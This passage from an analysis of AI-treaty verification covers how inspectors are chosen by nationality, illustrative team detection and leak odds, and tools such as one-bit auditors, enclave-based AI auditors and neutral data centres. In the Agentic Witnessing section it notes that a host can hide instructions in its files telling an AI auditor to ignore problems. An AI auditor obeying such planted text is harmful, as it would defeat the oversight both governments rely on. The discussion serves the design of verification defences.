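A strict host might exclude anyone who had studied or worked in the rival country. The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how many researchers would remain if both countries did this. Ma and Yang found that 31% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees work outside China, which is about 18% of the whole sample. Most of them are probably in the United States, where 38% of top researchers had Chinese first degrees in 2022, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That share has since risen by four percentage points. On these figures, about a fifth of the sample neither took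 a first degree in China or the United States nor works in either country.

A fifth of all NeurIPS authors would still be more than 5,000 people, far more than an inspectorate needs. But writing a good conference paper is a different skill from finding a hidden training run, and many authors have never worked with thousands of chips. Many are also students. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly half of China's researchers in a similar count by The Economist were still in education. The sample also misses engineers who publish nothing because their employers keep their work secret, and who may be the most likely to recognise a disguised run.

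Far fewer people have the right experience. Scher and Thiergart estimate that "hundreds to thousands" of people could contribute to the most advanced AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing. If there were 1,000, a fifth would leave 200, and some of those would know about chip factories rather than training runs. The true share is probably lower, because the leading developers are concentrated in the two excluded countries. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up.

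South Korea and Singapore look like the most promising sources of third-country experts. KAIST, a South Korean university, ranks third in the Carnegie data, behind two institutions in Beijing, and South Korea keeps 77% of the researchers it educates. Two Singaporean universities are in the top twenty. But South Korea is an American ally that hosts American troops, so China might object to its engineers almost as strongly as to Americans. Singapore has closer ties to both powers but fewer people to send.

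### Which nationality counts

Neither column of the table measures citizenship, the criterion most inspection treaties use. No count of leading AI researchers by citizenship seems to exist. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) comes closest, reporting that non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-related doctorates in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) calls a first degree only a "rough proxy" for where someone comes from.

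An engineer might be born in Hangzhou, study in Beijing, become a Canadian citizen and work for Google in Toronto. This engineer would be Chinese by birthplace, American by employer and a neutral third-country inspector by citizenship. The US government might worry about the engineer's relatives in Hangzhou, and the Chinese government about the engineer's loyalty to Google. A treaty that classified inspectors only by citizenship would address neither concern.

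Careers that span China and American AI companies are common. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays The Economist's finding that 15% of the people credited with OpenAI's GPT-5 model had at least one Chinese degree. It also cites a leaked list according to which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. If China refused every American citizen, an inspectorate could still propose a Chinese citizen on leave from Meta, and that choice would do little to reassure Beijing.

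Existing American export rules would classify the engineer in Toronto in two different ways. For deemed exports, the Commerce Department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it would treat the engineer as Canadian. The State Department's rules on military technology also count any citizenship a person used to hold, so under those rules showing the engineer a document would be an export to China as well as to Canada.

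China does not recognise dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another citizenship automatically loses the Chinese one. Dual nationality therefore causes trouble mainly for people from other countries. An inspectorate could list a Canadian-American as a Canadian, for example, unless the treaty required inspectors to declare every citizenship. A rule disqualifying anyone with citizenship of an excluded state would be easy to apply but sometimes harsh. Iran treats the children of Iranian fathers as its citizens wherever they are born, so the American ban on inspectors from states that sponsor terrorism could exclude a Canadian with an Iranian father who has never been to Iran.

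Excluding people by birthplace would be harsher still, and the evidence for it is weak. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. An American rule that assumed these researchers would return to China would have been wrong about most of them. But the ten who returned were unusually influential. They included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI developers.

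Moving home is not spying, and suspicion can also do harm. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation, and that 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese in a 2021 survey felt racially profiled by the US government. People who feel profiled may not volunteer for a job in which two governments will examine their families. Chinese-born engineers who have worked in both countries could be among the most useful inspectors, but they are also the easiest for either host to refuse.

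An inspector's next job may matter as much as their nationality. Nikkei Asia reports that Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. Moves within one country also carry secrets to competitors. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) mentions a researcher who left Anthropic for Google, partly because of Anthropic's statements about China. A Brazilian inspector could take a job at either company, or at Tencent, and a nationality rule would not prevent it. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of skilled staff. A similar limit at an AI inspectorate would make such moves more likely, because every inspector would eventually need a new job and the best-paid ones would be at the companies they had inspected.

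### A comparison of six-person teams

How much an inspection loses by excluding experts depends on how much better they are than their replacements at finding violations and how much more likely they are to leak secrets. Nobody has measured either difference, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a rival-state expert on an inspection finds a violation with probability 0.25 and leaks a secret with probability 0.05. For a third-country generalist (someone with technical training but no experience of large training runs), the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.01.

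A team misses a violation only when every member misses it. If six experts act independently and each misses with probability 0.75, they all miss with probability 0.75⁶, or about 0.18, so the team detects the violation with probability 0.82. The same method gives the chance of at least one leak.

| Rival-state experts | Third-country generalists | Chance of detection | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
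| 6 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

If the inspecting party requires a detection chance of at least 0.6, as in the earlier example about access, the all-expert and evenly mixed teams pass and the all-generalist team fails. A team of six needs only two experts to pass, so a host that wanted a deal but feared leaks would do best to accept exactly two rival-state experts, which halves the chance of a leak compared with accepting six.

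Under the same arithmetic, a host seems able to avoid rival-state inspectors altogether. Nine generalists would detect a violation with probability 0.61 and leak with probability 0.09, making them less likely to leak than a team of two experts and four generalists. If that were right, a host could solve the nationality problem by admitting a larger team.

### How well the assumptions hold

The nine generalists reach 0.61 only because the calculation treats their chances of finding the violation as independent. People with similar training tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half of all violations are so well disguised that no generalist would recognise them, and that each generalist catches the other half with probability 0.20. Each generalist's overall chance is still 0.10, but six together now reach only 0.37 and nine reach 0.43. A hundred would not get past 0.5. Three experts without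 that blind spot, working with three generalists, would still reach 0.68.

Experts have blind spots too, especially if they all learned in the same place. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford University that found China now produces leading researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. Such an engineer might miss a trick that is routine in California. This is a reason to mix experts from different companies and countries, which a ban on one nationality makes harder.

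Training neutral inspectors would help more than hiring extra ones, if it removed some of the blind spots. If each third-country inspector's chance rose from 0.10 to 0.15, six independent inspectors would reach 0.62 and pass without any rival-state experts. An inspectorate could plausibly achieve that modest individual improvement by having recruits search a practice data centre for violations that trainers had planted. AI agents that read logs might raise the figure further, if the host and the inspecting party could agree on which agent to trust.

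The need for experts would be greatest just after the treaty took effect, when technical monitoring was not yet ready and the neutral recruits had the least practice. UNMOVIC's critics similarly worried about losing UNSCOM's veterans.

Some of the work, such as counting chips, needs only an ordinary technician. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement, three of which rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. An interviewer needs enough technical knowledge to notice an inconsistent answer but may not need to have trained a large model. Excluding rival nationals from these jobs would weaken detection less than excluding them from reading training logs.

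The leak figures are less reliable than the detection figures, because a government can give all its citizens on a team the same orders. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Beijing uses an inspection to collect secrets, and that it then instructs every Chinese member to do so. The chance of a leak is 5% whether the team has one Chinese expert or six. Cutting the number from six to two would reduce detection without making leaks less likely. The mixed team is safer only to the extent that inspectors leak as individuals, out of carelessness, resentment or the hope of a job.

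One leak may also be enough to reveal a training method, and inspections recur. At 20 visits a year, the most that the two MIRI drafts allow for challenge inspections, the probability of at least one leak over a year would be 0.97 for the evenly mixed team and 0.70 for the all-generalist team. If a single leak caused most of the damage, choosing safer nationalities would delay the loss of the secret, but not for long.

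Third-country inspectors may also be less neutral than their nationality suggests, because their government could have its own AI ambitions or depend on a great power for weapons, loans or chips. If a third-country generalist leaked as often as a rival-state expert, the all-generalist team would leak with probability 0.26 and detect a violation with probability only 0.47. Excluding rival-state experts would then make detection much less likely without reducing the host's risk of a leak.

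### Removing the ablest inspectors one at a time

A host that wants to cheat could work down the table of teams, refusing one expert at a time while the inspectorate fills each vacancy with a generalist. Each refusal lowers the chance of detection by only four to nine percentage points, so none of them looks like obstruction. The chance of detection stays above 0.6 through the first four refusals and falls below it with the fifth.

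The list of proposed inspectors usually gives their qualifications, so the host can easily identify the most capable ones and refuse them. Refusing experts from the rival state will surprise no one, but the host needs an excuse to refuse experts from elsewhere, and it can often find one in their careers. If only a fifth of leading researchers have no link by first degree or workplace to the United States or China, a host can cite such a link against the other four-fifths. Beijing could object to a Korean who spent two years at Google, for example, and Washington to a Singaporean who studied in Shanghai. The host can meanwhile accept a few of the rival's less capable inspectors to appear reasonable.

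Iran's removal of experienced inspectors in 2023 shows that a host can refuse such people without shortening the list much. To notice the pattern, an inspectorate would have to compare the inspectors a host refused with those it accepted of the same nationality. Suppose the list includes 40 Chinese inspectors, five of whom can read a training log, and the United States refuses exactly those five. If it had picked five of the 40 at random, there would have been about a 1 in 658,000 chance of choosing that group. Nationality alone cannot explain the refusals, because the other 35 Chinese inspectors are still on the list.

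That does not prove bad faith, however. The engineers most likely to find a violation are also the ones who would learn most from the code, so an honest host that feared spying would strike the same five names. The inspectorate could help tell an honest host from a cheating one by offering equally skilled replacements from other countries, but only if it employs such people.

### Rules that would protect the experts

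A large pool of inspectors whom the host has approved in advance makes each refusal less damaging, but only if the pool includes enough people with the scarce skills. A treaty could set a minimum for each speciality, for example by requiring every host to keep at least ten accepted inspectors who can read training logs. Someone would have to certify who qualifies, and could do so by testing inspectors at the practice data centre. The results would also replace guesses such as 0.25 with measurements. The inspectorate should tell hosts only who passed, because a cheating host could use a ranking by score to reject the best inspectors first.

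Limits on refusals need the same care. If a host could refuse 10% of a list of 200 without giving reasons, it could refuse 20 people, including all five experts. A limit of one in five within each speciality would let it remove only one of them. But this limit could force a host to admit somebody it has good reason to think is a spy. The treaty could allow further refusals if the host showed its evidence in confidence to a small panel. Intelligence agencies would dislike this, because the evidence might reveal their sources, and the rival would want to know who sat on the panel.

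Replacement could also be automatic. When a host refuses an inspector, the next accepted person with the same speciality would take over at once, without another 30-day exchange of letters, so the host would gain nothing from delay. If nobody with that speciality was left, the treaty could treat the site as unverified, which under the MIRI draft would mean switching off its chips. The United States and China could veto that penalty, so it would deter only other hosts.

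Mixed pairs might be easier for hosts to accept. A rival-state expert would examine the log while a third-country partner wrote the notes and joined every conversation with staff. Three such pairs have the same calculated chances of detection (0.69) and of a leak (0.17) as the evenly mixed team. In practice, the partner could discourage questions unrelated to compliance, but could not stop the expert from remembering code. The partner would also learn from the expert, which may be the quickest way to train neutral inspectors. This would work only if the expert were willing to teach and the host did not object to each partner who became good at the job.

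International commercial arbitration offers a related model. Each side commonly chooses one arbitrator, who may be its own citizen. When an institution such as the International Chamber of Commerce appoints the presiding arbitrator, it normally picks someone from neither side's country under its rules. An AI inspection team could similarly have one engineer chosen by the United States, one chosen by China, and a leader from a third country, such as Brazil or Singapore, who signs the report. Both sides would keep their experts on the team, and neither could dictate the finding.

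The neutral leader would be most useful when the engineers disagreed about something they had found. If the Chinese engineer thought a gap in the Texas log was a hidden run and the American thought it was a maintenance shutdown, the leader could hear both and ask for more records. But an inspection team has to find its own evidence, unlike an arbitrator, who gets it from the lawyers. If the Chinese engineer missed the gap, the American would have little reason to point it out, and the leader would have nothing to decide. The model therefore depends on the host admitting a capable engineer from the other side.

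## Limiting what an inspector can take away

A host would find it easier to admit a capable engineer from a rival state if that engineer could check the site and leave with only a finding. Arms control treaties have come fairly close to this for missiles by using physical controls. The same controls would protect an AI developer less, because an engineer can memorize training methods.

### Escorts, covers and searches

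New START let Americans and Russians inspect each other's nuclear forces, so its rules show what two rivals thought they needed. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors travelled in the host country at the discretion of their escorts. Every missile had an identifying number, which inspectors read from a spot that an escort chose. Inspectors could store equipment at the point of entry under their own locks and seals, and nobody could access it unless both sides were present. If an inspector broke the rules, the host could have that person sent home and removed from the list of inspectors.

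Under New START, the host could also cover its warheads to hide their design, since inspectors only needed to count them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, it was the first such treaty under which inspectors verified the actual number of warheads on a missile. The earlier START I only had them confirm that the number did not exceed a maximum. Draft wording in a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2009, *cable 09STATE95978*, let the host use a separate cover for each warhead or a single hard one, provided that inspectors could still tell how many warheads there were.

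START I also listed the instruments that inspectors could bring. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* allows each inspector one flashlight, one magnetic compass and one pocket calculator, among other things. An escort with a list that detailed can spot an unapproved device without knowing what it does.

If the engineer from Beijing inspected the data centre in Texas under similar rules, the controls would work unevenly:

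| Control | AI secrets it would help protect | What a trained observer could still remember |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts | Work in other parts of the site, and the names of staff whom the inspector has no reason to meet | Whatever the job requires the inspector to see |
| Covers | Wiring, and equipment unrelated to the treaty | The number of chips, and roughly how much room the site has for more |
| Approved instruments | Model weights, complete code and exact plans, because the inspector has nothing to copy them onto | The main ideas in any code the inspector reads |
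| Searches on exit | Notes, printouts and memory cards that the inspector picked up inside | Training methods and test results |

Covers would work for counting chips, because a host could screen off the cables and leave only the serial numbers visible. They work poorly for code, because the covered lines may be the ones that break the treaty. An expert also has less to memorise than a beginner, because most training code resembles code the expert has already written. The expert only has to remember the differences, which are usually what the host wants to keep secret.

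### Promises and job bans

Once an inspector has gone home, the host has to rely on rules about what the inspector may say and whom the inspector may work for. International inspectors commonly promise to keep what they learn confidential, as UNSCOM's did, but someone has to enforce that promise. An inspectorate can dismiss an employee who breaks it, but an engineer who has returned to Beijing no longer needs the job. The Chinese government could prosecute the engineer, but it may have asked for the information itself.

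The host would also struggle to prove a breach. If an American training method turned up in a Chinese model a year after an inspection, the Chinese developer might have discovered it independently, hired someone who knew it or stolen it over the internet. A duty of confidentiality probably works better on a Brazilian inspector who wants another international post and whose government has no use for the secret.

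Harack and colleagues also suggest banning people who examine sensitive code or data from working for any state or leading AI company for a certain number of years. This would deal with an inspector who hoped to sell a method to a future employer, but it would do little about a government, which can question a returning citizen for a week without hiring them. At the salaries that senior AI engineers may earn, two years out of the industry could also cost an inspector between $1 million and $6 million, and an inspectorate that didn't make up the lost pay would lose many of its best candidates.

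### Auditors who may answer only yes or no

A stricter design limits what the auditor can report. In the version that Harack and colleagues describe, the auditor works inside a building that both sides have checked and continue to monitor. Automated tests examine the host's records first. The auditor then sees only the parts of the records, or summary figures about them, that the host has agreed to show. For each judgement, the auditor sends both governments a single bit indicating whether the records comply. Harack and colleagues leave the method of sending it open, but mention flags visible from far outside the building.

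A one-bit report stops the auditor from passing on secrets during the job. The auditor still remembers them afterwards, so Harack and colleagues also propose isolating auditors in the most sensitive cases. Auditors would live and work for years in places that the host had verified were disconnected from outside networks. They could read the most sensitive material early in their term and spend the rest of it on less sensitive work.

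Isolating inspectors only delays a leak, but in AI a delay may be enough. An engineer who went home after three years would bring back three-year-old methods, and competitors might have found better ones by then. The engineer's own skills would also be three years out of date, so an inspectorate would need a steady supply of new experts willing to give up several years of their careers and much of their family life. Harack and colleagues think the arrangement is unworkable in most situations and would keep it for a dispute that might otherwise destroy an important agreement.

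The one-bit report has its own weakness when the answer is no. If the engineer from Beijing reported a violation without giving reasons, the American government could neither correct a mistake nor rule out that Beijing had ordered the answer. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes the same problem in automated checks. A mismatched record may result from cheating, a fault in the testing software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure that reveals more at each stage until they know the cause. That is sensible, but an innocent host would still have to disclose more after a false alarm.

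### AI auditors that forget

An AI system could do the reading instead, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Antony Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, has built a prototype. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes it as an AI auditor that runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The auditor can open and search the host's files. The inspecting party sends it questions and receives one of four answers to each: true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter blocks any other reply, and the auditor keeps no memory between sessions.

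The limit on answers also limits how much can leak. Choosing among four answers conveys at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits. That is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights. Training methods are less well protected, because the inspecting party chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. A Chinese expert could use all 40 questions to ask whether the American developer had adopted particular techniques. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting the host reject questions unrelated to compliance, though the two sides would sometimes disagree about which questions were unrelated.

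Rowstron tested the prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers. The auditor had to determine, among other things, whether the code did what the paper described. When Rowstron deliberately paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the auditor answered no every time. It also detected that an early version of its own code lacked the question limit described in the draft paper. The audits took between about 20 and 85 minutes, which is quick by the standards of arms control.

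The system's answers were less consistent on vaguer questions, such as whether the code was complete or of professional quality. Those answers should not have depended much on which paper the system had read, yet 18 of 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. Whether an unusual piece of training code amounts to a banned technique is likely to be a similarly vague question.

The prototype also falls well short of what rivals would need. Rowstron's computer had no secure enclave, so the software simulated one. The tests used a Google model running outside the simulated enclave, so Google's servers received parts of the files. A smaller model could run entirely inside an enclave, but it would be worse at interpreting the files. A host can also hide instructions in its own files that tell the auditor to ignore problems. Rowstron sees no way to prevent this without making the audit worse,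 and relies on a signed record that would expose the trick later. The host holds the key to the detailed version of that record, so if China inspected a site in the United States, it would have to persuade the United States to open the record.

### A data centre that both sides guard

An auditor that reads only what the host supplies, whether human or machine, can miss a violation that the host has left out. Harack and colleagues address this with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but a changed file would produce a different string. Their design combines commitments with a "neutral data centre", which neither side controls alone:

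1. While the host's chips work, trusted equipment computes commitments to the code and data they use. The inspecting party receives the commitments, and the host keeps the files.
2. Later, the host brings the files to the neutral data centre, where computers confirm that they match the commitments.
3. Testing software checks the files against the treaty's rules. Both sides have reviewed the software, although the inspecting party may keep some test questions secret so that the host cannot prepare for them.
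4. The two governments learn the result, and the computers erase the files.

The equipment in the first step could be the AI chips themselves, some of which already have suitable security features, or separate devices on the network cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre, so that a developer could not secretly send out the results of undeclared work. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In the system Cankaya outlines for MIRI, the inspecting party would ask for a random sample of the files, and the tests would take place at the host's site, so the files would never leave it.

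The neutral data centre would preferably be in a country that favours neither side. Both sides would monitor the building, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside if it feared a raid. A cheating host could abuse that right by claiming to have detected an intruder just before a test it expected to fail. But the inspecting party would still have the commitments and could demand that the host bring the same files again.

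Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start at once, but acknowledge that the building's main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. One difficulty is that cutting the building off from outside networks protects the files, but both governments need information from inside to know that nobody has tampered with the equipment. The building would also attract other intelligence services, as an inspectorate's headquarters would. Harack and colleagues consider the building's feasibility a major unsettled question for AI verification as a whole.

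### What code can promise and people cannot

The case for accepting these difficulties is that an inspector's memory is a worse problem. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that people notice and recall things they were not sent to find, whereas programmers can write code that neither remembers nor transmits anything beyond the agreed result. Both sides can inspect the code "down to the byte" before it runs, but they cannot inspect a person that way, whatever the person's nationality.

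The argument is strong for code, but code runs on chips, which governments can't inspect nearly as well. In an earlier report, Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Two governments could therefore agree on every line of a program but not on whether the machine would run it faithfully.

As evidence that the approach works, Harack cites a demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the American developer Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the demonstration in detail. The institute wanted to test a model without showing Anthropic its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep its model hidden from the institute. The demonstration used public substitutes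 rather than real secrets, with GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

A researcher first wrote the test using fake versions of the model and data. Staff on both sides reviewed and approved the code. The encrypted model and questions then went to a secure enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, which ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

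The demonstration showed that two organisations could jointly approve a test and run it without handing each other the model or the questions. The researcher could still see the model's full design. Harack believes that companies and oversight bodies could already use the method at scale, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the 2024 trial missed the central goal because neither side had confidential material to protect.

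A second trial reached that goal in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Google did not see the questions, and the testers did not see the model's weights. The system also has a software equivalent of New START's covers, which lets either side black out lines of its code. The enclave confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This check shows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, but it would not show that the code was free of a banned training technique.

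The team couldn't apply the covers to everything. Gemini depended on some of Google's private functions, which would have taken too much engineering to replace, so part of the code went unchecked. AVERI, the nonprofit that ran the MLCommons questions, knowingly accepted this. The test also ran in Google's cloud, and a Google service verified the enclave. These compromises were reasonable between organisations that wanted the trial to succeed, but China would have little reason to accept them in a test of an American model.

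### Whether it would withstand a great power

Confidential computing, the general name for work inside such enclaves, began as a commercial product that protects a customer from a dishonest cloud company, as long as that company and the chip's manufacturer don't work together. In both trials the cloud company and the chipmakers were American. Beijing would have to assume that Washington could order them to cooperate, and Washington would make the same assumption about Beijing if Huawei built the enclave.

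Harack concedes that if the United States or China tried hard to break today's systems, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them", and so recommends the systems for commercial models but not for state secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly finds that enclaves on AI chips need more research before governments could rely on them. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial progress, states could get around both the checks built into chips and those attached to them. The training methods of a leading American developer are commercial property, but a government that feared losing an AI race would probably guard them like state secrets.

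Cankaya's system is meant to work without any chip that both sides must trust. Each side would trust only devices made at home, and the two sides' devices would do the same calculations and compare results. A Chinese device would therefore sit on the cables in Texas. To stop it from smuggling out secrets, the system would give the Americans a copy of everything the device sent, so they could repeat the calculation and notice anything extra. The design is promising, but Cankaya presents it as a draft for experts to criticise.

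### Who builds and guards the equipment

Someone still has to install that device. Cankaya's plan assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and every machine they touch. Cankaya suggests guards from diverse backgrounds and similarly mixed inspection teams whose members watch each other. The plan is meant to replace human inspectors where possible, but it still raises the question of where the guards and inspectors come from.

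The question is easier to answer for these jobs than for reading code, because an inspectorate could find ordinary technicians in Brazil, Kenya or almost anywhere else. A host that distrusts a technician can also examine the work afterwards, but it can't check what an engineer remembers from reading code.

Examination has limits too, because a spy may need only one doctored device. If a Texas site had 100 devices and the Americans took 20 apart at random, they would have only a one in five chance of finding the doctored one. Random checks work much better against a developer that has to cheat repeatedly to train a model. One round of checks would not be enough either. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return after the host does maintenance, so each repair could bring foreign technicians back to the site.

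China might not be content with Brazilian technicians anyway. It would want to know that they had installed its devices correctly and that nobody had bribed them, and the surest way would be to send its own technicians. The United States could probably accept a Chinese technician who worked under escort with approved tools and never saw any code. If the automated tests left an anomaly unexplained, Harack and colleagues would let human auditors look at the records. The United States would then face the harder decision of whether to let a Chinese engineer be one of those auditors.
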